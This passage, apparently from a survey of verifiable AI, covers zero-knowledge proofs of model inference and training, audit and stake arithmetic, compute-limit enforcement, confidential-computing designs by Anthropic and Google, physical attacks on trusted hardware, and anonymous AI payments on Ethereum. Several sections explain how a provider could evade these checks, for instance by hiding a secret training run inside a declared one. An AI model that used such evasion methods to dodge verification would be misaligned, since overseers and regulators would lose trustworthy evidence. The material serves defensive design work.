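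With a 100-token prompt, the three test tokens have 176,851 possible sets of positions, so the provider is unlikely to guess the right one. But if it skipped one token at random, it would still pass the test 97% of the time. A second version of the protocol therefore adds one of 100 noise patterns to every real token. The user tries to recognise the pattern in the model's output, and a provider that skipped a token would have at most a 1% chance of guessing that token's pattern.

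The user recognises the right pattern about 99% of the time at each position, but the protocol requires a match at every position. If the errors were independent, an honest run on 128 tokens would pass only 28% of the time. Accepting a few mismatches would fix this but also make cheating easier.

On Llama-2-7B, the second version took 22.1 seconds to generate one token, compared with 369.7 seconds for zkLLM. For 100 tokens, it took 2,260 seconds and zkLLM took 35,860. The team describes this as about 15 times faster. FlashProve has since removed that advantage, though it ran on a newer GPU and does not hide the prompt from the provider. The second version is now mainly of interest to users who want to encrypt their prompts anyway.

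It also needs two companies that don't collude. The encryption in this test splits the prompt into two shares, and the companies could combine them to read the prompt and find the test tokens.

### The arithmetic of audits and stakes

Suppose 1% of a provider's answers are false, an auditor checks a random 1% of all answers, and a check catches 90% of the false ones. The chance that any one answer is false, audited and caught is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.00009. Over 50,000 answers, the chance of at least one detection is

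$$1 - (1 - 0.00009)^{50{,}000} \approx 0.989,$$

or about 99%. The auditor has to check only 500 answers, as long as the provider cannot predict which ones. But the provider will have given about 500 false answers by then, and the auditor will have caught only four or five of them. A customer who receives just 100 answers would have less than a 1% chance of a detection, so customers need to pool their results or share an auditor.

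The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on the number of checks, not the provider's size. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 perfect checks have a 96% chance of exposing a provider that falsifies one answer in 1,000. Those checks would need about a hundred-thousandth of the computing behind a day's traffic on OpenRouter, a large service that passes requests to many models.

A stake can turn these odds into a deterrent. Let $a$ be the share of answers that the auditor checks, $d$ the chance that a check catches a false answer, $S$ the stake and $g$ the provider's gain per false answer. Cheating stops paying when

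$$a \times d \times S > g.$$

With $a$ = 1% and $d$ = 90%, the stake has to be more than 111 times the gain. If a cheaper model saves the provider one cent per answer, a stake of $1.12 is enough, as long as the auditor reports immediately and the provider loses the stake at the first detection. If the auditor reports once a month and the provider can give a million false answers in between, it gains $10,000 before anyone stops it, so the stake has to exceed that amount.

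If a contract releases $10 million when a model approves a transaction, the same audits would require a stake of more than $1.1 billion. Even if the auditor checked every answer, a 90% catch rate would require a stake of more than $11 million. Few providers could put up that much for each request. The stake also would not deter an intruder who had taken over the provider's computers, because the money would belong to somebody else.

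The formula also leaves out the victim's loss. A false medical answer might save the provider one cent and kill a patient, yet the stake that deters the provider would be as small as for a false film recommendation.

A full proof doesn't depend on what the provider stands to gain, so it makes sense to save proofs for the most important answers. Virani proposes scoring each request by the money involved, its exposure to attack and the sensitivity of its data. Low-scoring requests would get a hardware attestation, mid-scoring ones an optimistic check, and high-scoring ones a zero-knowledge proof. Virani estimates that for one small language model this would cut blockchain fees by 61% compared with proving everything, although several of the paper's figures are projections. Attackers would have a reason to make valuable requests look unimportant, which Virani lists as an unsolved problem.

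## Proving how a model was trained

The checks on hosted models all start from a commitment to the weights, which doesn't show where the weights came from. A provider could attach a valid proof to every answer from a model it had trained on stolen medical records, or with ten times the computing it reported. Some laws depend on the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act counts a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and regulators rely on developers to report the figure.

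In each training step, the model predicts the next word throughout a batch of texts, a procedure called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the errors, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly. A full proof of training has to cover all three operations in each of perhaps 100,000 steps.

### Earlier proofs, one step at a time

The first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, *zkDL* (2023), handled image networks with tens of millions of weights. Kaizen (2024) took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of the image classifier VGG-11, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that the VGG-11 in that test was a simplified version with 10 million weights. That paper's own method, in which an auditor reruns the training, takes only six seconds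 per step for training and auditing, but the customer has to trust the auditor.

VeriLoRA can prove fine-tuning of language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, but only with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It doesn't cover pre-training, the long first phase that creates a model, because pre-training changes every weight. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts VeriLoRA's proving time at 122 to 249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the slower rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take 288 days.

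Other researchers prove something about the finished model instead of proving each training step. Liang and colleagues prove how well a committed model predicts texts that an auditor picks after the commitment. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on how close the model is to the optimum. These methods avoid the computation needed to prove every step, but a regulator could not use them to learn how much computing the training took.

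### A record that the trainer cannot rewrite

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a system for checking the training of the largest models. Nobody has built it yet. The prover is the company that trains the model, and the verifier is an auditor, who might work for a regulator or for the other side of a treaty.

1. Before training, the company writes a specification of one complete training step: the model's layers, the number formats, the order of additions and the way the program shuffles the data. It then publishes
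$$h = H\big(H(\text{spec}) \,\|\, R(\text{data}) \,\|\, R(w_0)\big),$$
where $R$ is a Merkle root, $w_0$ are the starting weights and $\|$ joins strings together. The auditor commits to a secret random number.
2. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset, and the company proves that it ran one full step on them as specified.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six blocks of intermediate numbers in every layer at every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights in 126 layers, this gives 756 Merkle roots per step. The company publishes them in a chain, much like the blocks of a blockchain.
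4. Devices on the network cables hash the messages that the machines send one another.
5. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last entry and reveals the random number, which determines the steps and values to check.
6. The company reloads the weights for each chosen step, reruns it and proves that the results match the published roots and the network record.

The company therefore learns which steps the auditor will check only when it can no longer change the record.

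The network devices matter because the company produces everything else in the record. Without them, it could invent a consistent set of numbers for a run that never happened. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the devices. In the weaker one, the company's own network cards sign the traffic that passes through them, so the auditor has to trust the cards' maker. Neither version captures messages between GPUs inside the same machine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes similar devices for every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world.

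Storing the weights from every training step could become a problem. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes up 810 GB, so the last 100 steps need 81 TB, which is modest for a large data centre, but all 100,000 steps would need 81,000 TB. To answer questions about any step without storing every copy, the company would have to recreate old weights exactly from occasional backups, or the auditor would have to check each stretch of the run before the company deletes those weights.

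### Checking the GPU's own arithmetic

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that proving an integer version of the model, as FlashProve does, is not enough for training, because the auditor wants to know what the GPUs actually computed. GPUs usually multiply numbers in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, and add the products in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format.

The blueprint still uses whole-number equations, but they describe the floating-point calculation itself, including its rounding. Each number has a sign, an exponent and a string of significant digits. In BF16, for example, 1.5 is $192 \times 2^{-7}$ and 1.25 is $160 \times 2^{-7}$. To check their product, the proof multiplies 192 by 160 and adds the exponents, which gives $30{,}720 \times 2^{-14}$, or 1.875. Further equations check that the GPU added this product to the running total correctly and rounded it by the standard rule.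 One multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. Functions such as GELU need only a lookup table with 65,536 entries, one for each possible 16-bit input.

FlashProve's random-vector test for matrix products does not work here, since rounding can make two honest calculations disagree. The auditor instead picks 4,605 random entries of each matrix, and the proof recomputes those. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is

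$$0.99^{4{,}605} \approx 10^{-20}.$$

A typical matrix in Llama 3.1 405B has about 34 million entries, so if only one were wrong, the auditor would find it about once in 7,300 tries.

### Keeping the architecture secret

The proof comes from a zkVM, software that can prove that any program ran correctly. Here the program is a checker that everyone can read. It takes the company's specification as a secret input, confirms that the specification matches the published hash, and works through the operations it lists. The auditor sees the hash and a proof of about 200 KB, but never the specification, the weights or the data.

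Auditors need to inspect only one program because the same checker works for every model. They can still use the published record to work out the number of layers and estimate the model's size, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that companies already have to disclose this to regulators.

### How the estimate fell from 500,000-fold to a few percent

The blueprint cites an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the extra cost at 2% to 10%, or $2–10 million on a $100 million training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

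Most of the saving comes from proving much less. The GPUs do the calculations outside the proof, which checks only a sample of the results. Even so, proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. At that price, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the cost of training. The low figure is therefore the price of a spot check, whereas the older estimate was for systems that prove every calculation.

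Few of the figures come from measurements:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making GPU results repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% slower | Measured on a 7-billion-weight Llama model with eight H100 GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimated for improved software; the existing version adds 1.6% to 3.3% |
| Storing 100 steps of weights | Under 0.1% | Calculated |
| Equations per multiplication and addition | About 90 | Estimated, with a range of 50 to 150 |
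| Proving speed | 1 million equations per second per GPU | Assumed from existing software |
| Proof of one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Calculated from the two rows above |
| All checks during a run | $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget | Calculated |

The first row makes up most of the total, and it was measured on a model less than a fiftieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The slowdown grew with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. The test also left out tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting one layer among several GPUs. With existing software, the best repeatable setting for tensor parallelism cuts communication speed between GPUs by 64%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect this to have little effect on the total time because GPUs can calculate while they communicate, but have not tested this on a full run.

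The $326,000 would pay for 10,000 very small checks, 600 medium-sized ones and only ten proofs of a full step. The paper's security calculation assumes the auditor samples 1,000 steps. If 1% of all steps were false, the auditor would miss all the false ones about once in 23,000 runs. Proving 1,000 steps in full would cost about $14 million, more than the whole 2% to 10%.

### Thirteen open problems

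| Kind of problem | Number | What researchers still need |
|---|---|---|
| Proof methods | 3 | A faster test for floating-point matrix products, fewer equations per calculation, and a proof of backpropagation |
| Repeatable computation | 2 | Repeatable attention calculations with less than 5% slowdown, and exact descriptions of how each type of GPU rounds |
| Hardware witnesses | 4 | Network devices that hash 400 gigabits per second, a way to match network messages to the model's numbers, a view inside each machine, and a way to tell hardware faults from cheating |
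| Other kinds of training | 3 | Support for mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and runs across several data centres |
| Software tools | 1 | A converter from ordinary training code to the specification |

Backpropagation is the hardest step to prove. The earlier systems proved it in whole-number arithmetic, but nobody has done so for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. The first target is a model with one million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to redesign the protocol if they met a fundamental obstacle here.

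Hardware faults also complicate the checks, which require an exact match. GPUs occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, and a run of this size might have 100 to 1,000 such events. Any of them could make an honest company fail a check, and dishonest companies could try to pass off their changes as faults.

The blueprint estimates that a proof of concept companies could deploy would take about 36 months, which would be mid-2029, and that custom verification chips would take six to ten years. The schedule depends on solving several hard problems in parallel. In a Manifund proposal to fund follow-up work, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), one of the blueprint's co-authors writes that the most likely failure is that no protocol turns out to be both secure and affordable.

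*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B", to be used if they mature. In its plan A, the evaluators also sample a committed record, but they examine it on computers with no outside connection. Plan A looks better for an early agreement if both sides can agree on how to secure the room holding those computers, because the company has to rerun the sampled steps under either plan.

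Even a finished system would at first cover only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose this case because it is the simplest, takes the largest share of training compute and comes before any fine-tuning. But most leading models are mixtures of experts, and the specification cannot fix in advance which expert will process each token. Reinforcement learning, an increasingly important later phase, is also harder to cover because the model trains on its own random outputs. The blueprint outlines extensions for both, but until they work, the protocol could not check most of the models that a regulator cares about.

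### Enforcing a compute threshold

The first intended use is to enforce limits on training compute, in law or in a treaty. The company would publish a maximum number of operations before training. The proofs would then carry a running total $F$ that has to satisfy

$$F_t = F_{t-1} + F_{\text{step}} \quad \text{and} \quad F_t \le F_{\max}.$$

Suppose the limit is $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations and each step takes $9 \times 10^{19}$. The company can prove 100,000 steps but no more, because another step would exceed the limit. The checker calculates the number of operations per step from the secret specification, so the auditor learns that the run stayed within the limit without learning the model's design.

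A company that wanted to exceed the limit could secretly use a larger model, more data or more steps. A larger weight matrix would not fit the shape in the specification, and extra steps would show up as extra network messages. If the company trained on twice the declared data, half of the steps would use texts missing from the committed dataset, so seven random checks would have a $1 - 2^{-7}$, or about 99%, chance of catching it. The blueprint estimates that checking only for these kinds of cheating would cost $15,000 to $25,000. This kind of check is the blueprint's most convincing application, since a company can't greatly understate its compute without affecting many steps.

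Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the technology to exist before governments start negotiating. They contrast the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which have inspections, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a means of verification. Baker and colleagues add that someone still has to show that a limit on operations would address the danger.

### Runs that nobody declares

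A proof that one run used $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations does not show whether a second run took place in another building. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the task of checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules from that of checking that there are no undeclared uses. The blueprint addresses only the first task.

A company could even hide a secret training run inside a declared one. The basic protocol does not prove that the starting weights are random, so the company could commit to a model it had already trained elsewhere and start the count from zero. It could also run the declared training honestly except at a single step, where it would replace the weights with those from the secret run. An auditor who checked 1,000 of 100,000 steps would have only about a 1% chance of checking that step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses in general terms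 and list possible upgrades, including a proof for every step, but none is ready to deploy.

In known data centres, inspectors could compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. This comparison is imprecise because AI chips may run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, so a company could claim that its declared run was inefficient and use the spare capacity for something else. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes testing instead for a property that ordinary inference has and that, the paper argues, frontier training cannot have. A data centre could then keep its work confidential and still show that it was not training a frontier model.

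Cryptography helps little with hidden data centres, since somebody has to find the computers before anyone can ask for a proof. Finding them requires other methods, such as satellite images, chip-sale tracking, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues count 1,254 named contributors to Google's first Gemini models, any of whom might have reported a violation. They expect whistleblowing to become a weaker safeguard if AI takes over more of the engineering.

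### From raw data to a deployed answer

The framework by Balan and colleagues treats training as one of six stages in a longer process, and each stage has its own kind of evidence.

| Stage | What the evidence can show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting raw data | Who signed each file | Whether the contents are true |
| Cleaning and preparing data | Some individual changes | A way to verify the whole stage |
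| Training | Single steps, including fine-tuning of models with up to 13 billion weights | A proof for the full pre-training of a large model |
| Testing | A committed model's score on a set of questions | Whether the questions test the right thing |
| Answering users | Which committed model produced an answer | Proofs cheap enough for every answer |
| Removing data from a model | That the developer carried out a stated removal procedure | A link to all the earlier stages |

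The proofs for each stage also have to connect. Suppose a hospital wants to trace an AI's answer back to licensed medical records. FlashProve could link the answer to a committed model, and the blueprint could link a model to its training data. But FlashProve commits to an integer version of the weights, while the blueprint commits to the original floating-point numbers, so the developer would also have to prove that it converted the weights correctly. If the model went through reinforcement learning in between, that phase would need a proof as well.

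The developer also has to show that the training data came from the licensed records. If nobody can verify the cleaning stage, the developer could commit to the real records and then train on different ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) partly solves this problem for fine-tuning. Its proof fails if the developer uses an example that the data policy does not allow, exceeds a quota for some type of data, or skips an update. The hospital could use it to enforce a list of approved records, but someone would still have to check each record before it went on the list.

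## Hardware that signs what it runs

A hospital that sends patient records to a hosted model may want proof of which model answered without letting the hosting company read the records. A trusted execution environment keeps the records private because even the machine's operating system can't read the protected program's memory, whereas with FlashProve the company needs the prompt to produce the proof. The hospital can send its records once it has checked the hardware's signed report.

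### From a key in the chip to a released secret

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes how to build such a service. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in the hardware and vouches for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. The security chip combines these hashes into one value, called a measurement. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th program to load, then
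$$m_i = H\big(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(p_i)\big),$$
so a change to any program, or to their order, changes the final measurement.
3. The last program to load creates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. The hardware then signs a report that contains the final measurement and the fresh public key.
4. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones. If both are in order, it encrypts a secret with the fresh public key and sends it back. The secret might be the key that unlocks a model's weights.

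Suppose an employee of the hosting company adds a line to the program that saves every prompt to a disk. The altered program will still run, but its measurement is not on the list, so the key server does not send it the key. The program then has the weights and prompts only in encrypted form.

### A request in Anthropic's design

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* applies this procedure to Claude. The company wants to protect users' data and make its model weights harder to steal. Some AI chips don't fully support confidential computing, so the design puts a small program called the loader, which runs on its own virtual machine, between the chip and everything else.

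A request reaches Anthropic's servers in encrypted form. The first server decrypts it, turns the text into tokens and encrypts them. A second server passes the encrypted request to the loader, mostly using software that cannot read it. The loader decrypts the request, has the AI chip run the model, and encrypts the answer before sending it back. The loader also decrypts the model's weights and never releases them.

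The security chip measures each stage of the startup, and the result shows whether the loader is running the approved code with its debugging features off. Most of the second server's software doesn't need this check, so engineers can change it often without weakening the protection. The loader accepts only programs signed by a build server that makes sure several engineers have reviewed the code.

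This doesn't tell a user which model answered. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that works with many models, so the loader's measurement doesn't cover the weights and is the same for a large model as for a small one.

A measurement also means little to someone who has never seen the program, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties read the source code. The company that compiles it could still secretly add code, so the paper suggests a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file and can compare hashes. The key server also has to remove old versions from its list, because a loader with a known vulnerability can still produce a genuine report.

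Whoever controls that list chooses the programs, so if Anthropic runs the key server, its users have to trust Anthropic's choice. The company is exploring key servers run by others, but describes the whole design as "just a sketch of our research".

### A request in Google's design

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. According to Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, its first uses included summarising recordings on Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the system, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed it for Google. A recording's transcript would travel roughly as follows:

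1. The phone encrypts the transcript so that only a holder of a certain private key can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.
2. The transcript reaches a frontend server, which runs in a trusted execution environment on an AMD processor. The private key is in a separate system, Keystore, which decrypts for the server only if it presents a valid token.
3. Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs across Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation.
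4. A second protected server chooses a machine with Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, which runs a Gemini model. The servers check each other's credentials before they exchange data.
5. Another server checks the summary against Google's policies, and the summary goes back to the phone.

The phone checks that the server can use the right key, but relies on Google's own systems to check the hardware's report. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, the published summary of NCC Group's review, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) call Borg Prime the central gatekeeper. They conclude that the design strongly protects against a rogue administrator, but that outsiders could still get the data if Google "as a whole organization" decided to let them.

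They consider this unavoidable because the hardware has to process readable data, and whoever designs the hardware could include a way to copy it. In theory, a company could compute on encrypted data or split the work among several companies, but both methods are still far too slow for large models.

Ten consultants spent 100 working days on the review and the public summary. They did not examine the AMD-based platform or the phone apps. One of the weaknesses they found could reveal which user had sent a request under particular conditions, though they rated it hard to exploit.

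| | Anthropic and Pattern Labs | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Research sketch | In use since November 2025 |
| What the hardware measures | The startup software, the loader and its settings | The startup software, the operating system and the server programs |
| Who checks the report | A key server | Borg Prime |
| What outsiders can inspect | The loader's source code, if the owner publishes it | Hashes of the server programs in a public ledger, and a summary of the audit |
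| What users take on trust | The data centre, the software that separates virtual machines, and the key server's list | The TPUs, Borg Prime, Keystore and the data centre |

Google's ledger is a fixed record of the programs the company has declared. But in the first release, outside experts could not inspect the attestation evidence, so they could not confirm that the servers were running those programs. Google said it would make this inspection possible later.

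Other services have since opened more of the system to outsiders. Apple now runs part of its private AI service on Google's cloud, and *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that the two companies built open-source software for the host machines so that others can inspect it. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes an option for Google's business customers to have Intel check the attestation before a key server releases any keys. These customers don't have to rely on Google for the check, but those whose programs run on Intel processors then rely on Intel for both the chip and the check.

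Software can also undermine a correct measurement. If a program reads a settings file that the hardware never hashed, somebody could edit the file to change the program's behaviour without changing the report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that every unmeasured input can become a vulnerability. Before WhatsApp's AI service launched, the firm found several flaws that compromised the service's privacy, and Meta has fixed them all.

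### Speed, secrecy and model size

Chrapek (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that Nvidia's H100 GPUs processed text 4% to 8% slower with confidential computing switched on. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. They did not time the attestation or test whether the protection works.

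The GPU does its arithmetic at full speed, and the slowdown comes from encrypting what goes in and out. Sending the GPU one instruction took 15.7 microseconds with encryption and 3.45 without it. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions separately for each step of text generation, a protected step took 2.41 times as long as an unprotected one. Bundling the instructions reduced the ratio to 1.04. This is why some standard software loses 30% to 40% of its speed until somebody reconfigures it. Training on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13% of its speed because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted results.

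| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for inference | 1% to 8% less text per second | 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time (FlashProve) |
| Who can read the prompt | Only the protected program, if the encryption runs all the way to it | The provider |
| Who can read the weights | Only the protected program, if the owner encrypts them beforehand | The provider |
| Largest model tested | 397 billion weights | 400 billion weights |
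| Main assumptions | The chip's design, the maker's keys and physical security | Hard mathematical problems and a correct verifier |

The two methods have handled models of similar size, but FlashProve covers at most 1,024 tokens at a time, while Asad and Grunseid ran texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Attestation can also cover the floating-point model that customers use, including its random choice of words, because the hardware only has to hash the program. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, extends the encryption to 72 connected GPUs, according to VentureBeat, so larger models should fit too.

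Attestation costs far less than zero-knowledge proofs, so a customer who trusts the chip's maker and the data centre has little reason to pay for a proof of every answer.

### When someone can reach the machine

Researchers with physical access to servers have broken the protection on current AMD and Intel processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that they compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data while programs were running. AMD does not plan a fix because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP, the technology Google uses for its protected servers.

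Intel (2025) took much the same position on two related attacks on older processors, and acknowledged that they could threaten the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could produce a validly signed report for a program that never ran in protected hardware. After researchers extended one of the attacks to newer servers, Intel (2025) maintained its position in a second notice.

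Intel says a protection mode on its newer processors can defend against one type of attack. AMD released fixes for another physical-access problem in December 2025, although it considered that problem out of scope too, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Nvidia also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the H100 protects against, according to noze.

Intel advises customers to find out how well the machines they trust are physically protected, and says that operators can use attestation to show which machines they control. This is reasonable advice for a hospital that rents computers in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers or a dishonest employee. It is much less useful to a regulator checking an AI company that owns its chips, because the company also controls the building. It is also much less useful for a treaty between rival states, because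 each could take its own machines apart in private.

### The Institute for Progress proposal

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes hardware designed to resist tampering, even by its owner. The aim is to let AI companies prove claims about their models without handing over the weights or the data. IFP compares today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers couldn't tell how far a car had been driven and were reluctant to pay.

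The proposal would add four parts to an AI chip:

- a "guarantee processor", which checks claims about how the chip is used and can also enforce rules
- a connection that puts this processor in the path of the chip's data, so that the rest of the machine needs no trust
- an enclosure that detects tampering, wipes the secrets and disables the chip
- a secure way to update the processor's software

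A company could then prove that a model had passed a given test or that its training had stayed below a limit on computing. The chip could also stop at that limit unless licensed to continue, like Omohundro and Tegmark's hardware that requires a proof before acting. More ambitiously, IFP hopes to prove that a developer did not train a model on certain data, such as data useful for biological weapons.

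IFP asks for a three-year programme with about $30 million in funding. The money could go to competing teams, in the style of the US defence research agency DARPA, or to a single non-profit set up for the purpose. Chip and software specialists would first build a prototype and show that it works in a realistic setting. They would then work with chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers on a full design, covering energy use, speed and maintenance, and push for its adoption. The work would be public so that independent researchers could look for weaknesses and backdoors.

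The budget would pay for a demonstration, not mass production. IFP argues that companies won't develop the technology in time on their own, because none has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. But chip makers have already built some of it, including encryption and attestation across many GPUs. They have left out protection against the hardware's owner, and the responses from AMD and Intel suggest they are unlikely to add it without outside pressure, so it is a sensible target for public money.

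It is also the hardest part to get right, because the enclosure relies on tamper sensors, as the lock on the DNA synthesiser did. Updates bring back a familiar problem too. Engineers need them to fix security holes, but whoever can sign an update can also change the rules the chip enforces.

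## AI agents with money and keys on Ethereum

Another group of proposals concerns what an AI can buy. Buterin writes in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* that around the start of 2026, people went from mostly asking chatbots questions to giving tasks to agents, which think for a long time and may use hundreds of tools. Some of those tools cost money. An agent can pay for them on a blockchain without a bank account, because it needs only a private key to sign payments.

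In February 2026 Buterin outlined what Ethereum could do for AI. According to RNWY, a platform where agents can register, people would run models on their own computers, pay for other companies' models without linking their requests to their identity, and have their own software check the proofs and attestations that come back. ForkLog reports that agents would also use Ethereum to pay for online services, hire other agents and post deposits, and perhaps later to settle disputes through contracts. OneKey (2026) adds that when a transaction is too complex to read, AI would help people understand it before they sign.

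This is much less ambitious than Carlson's plan to put an AI's values on a ledger. Here the ledger handles payments and records, and each owner decides how much money to trust their agent with.

### Paying for a model without an account

Someone who uses an online model through an ordinary account leaves the provider with a record that ties every prompt to a payment method. On 1 October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation and the Open Anonymity Project, an open-source privacy effort, launched a payment system called zkAPI to prevent this. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models*, describes how it works:

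1. The user deposits ether (Ethereum's currency) or a dollar token such as USDC in a contract, which records the balance as a private note.
2. Software on the user's device produces a zero-knowledge proof that some funded note backs the request, without revealing which one.
3. A zkAPI server checks the proof and issues a temporary key with a spending cap.
4. The user sends prompts directly to the model's provider with this key.
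5. When the key expires, the server deducts the cost from the user's private balance.

Prompts sent with the same key can be linked to the same customer, so privacy depends on how often the software requests a new key.

The system implements a design that Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, published in February. In the original version, each request uses up a numbered ticket. The user chooses a secret $k$ and deposits an amount $D$, and the contract adds the hash of $k$ to a Merkle tree. Each ticket reserves the highest price a request could cost, $C_{\max}$. Once the provider knows the actual cost, it signs a refund for the difference. To use ticket number $i$, counting from zero, the user proves in zero knowledge that their hash is in the tree, that their refunds carry the provider's signature, and that the refunds' total $R$ satisfies

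$$(i+1)\,C_{\max} \le D + R.$$

With a deposit of $10 and a maximum price of $1, the user can send ten requests at once. If each turns out to cost 20 cents, the provider refunds 80 cents per request, and the user can spend the refunds on more tickets. The user can make 46 requests in all, for $9.20. The remaining 80 cents is too little to reserve another ticket.

A customer might try to use one ticket for two different prompts. To deter this, each request includes a point on a secret line. The line's slope $a$ is the hash of $k$ and the ticket number, $x$ is the hash of the prompt, and

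$$y = k + a x.$$

A single point doesn't reveal $k$, for the same reason that FlashProve can hide data behind a random slope, but two points do. If one prompt gives the point (2, 11) and the other gives (4, 17), the slope is 3 and $k$ is 11 − 3 × 2 = 5. Anyone who knows $k$ can claim the customer's deposit. The provider notices a reused ticket because each request also carries a serial number, called a nullifier, that is the hash of $a$. Requests that use the same ticket have the same nullifier, but the nullifiers of different tickets look unrelated.

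Crapis and Buterin also want providers to be able to punish customers who break their rules, for instance by asking how to build a weapon. The customer makes a separate deposit, which the provider can destroy but not keep, so it has no financial reason to invent violations. The blockchain records each destroyed deposit, so outsiders can see how often a provider does this, but they can't tell whether it was fair because the provider doesn't have to publish the evidence. The post doesn't explain how the contract finds the right deposit when the nullifier doesn't identify the customer. One way might be to let customers withdraw their deposits only if they can prove that none of their tickets has been flagged.

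### How requests can still give the customer away

The replies to the February post found several weaknesses. A former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that, besides the payment, a provider sees the length of each answer, the time it takes to produce and the size of the refund, which together could link a customer's requests. He suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes at flat prices. Customers would pay about 20% to 40% more because they wouldn't use their full allowance, but the provider could no longer overstate the cost of an answer. Customers can't dispute an overstated cost without giving up their anonymity.

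The same engineer found a flaw in a second version of the design, which replaced the accumulated refunds with one encrypted total. The customer sent this total to the provider along with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof leaked nothing, but the provider could recognise the total because it had signed the same encrypted value after the previous request. In a simulation, he recovered each customer's whole chain of requests this way. Crapis then added a step that disguises the total each time.

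Another reply to *ZK API Usage Credits* noted that the deposit is a public transaction. An exchange that checked the customer's identity may know who made the deposit. Observers could therefore learn that a particular person uses a private AI service, though not what they ask it.

Writing style or personal details in a prompt can also identify its author. Unlinkable payments are still useful, because a provider that can't connect separate sessions can't combine a question about a neighbourhood restaurant with a politically dangerous one. Faridi (2026), in *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Unveils “Paranoid Mode” Privacy Stack For AI Agents*, reports that Buterin has since added more protection to his own agent, which combines zkAPI with Tor, a network that hides internet addresses, and rewrites prompts on the user's device before sending them.

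None of this shows which model answered. For that, the customer would still need something like FlashProve or an attestation.

### Hiring an agent nobody knows

Agents that hire one another need a way to find each other and decide which ones to trust. For example, a publisher's agent might want to hire another agent to translate a manual. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard that went live in early 2026, provides three public registries for this.

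1. The **identity registry** gives the translation agent a number, in the form of a token that its owner holds. The token points to a file that lists what the agent does and how to reach it.
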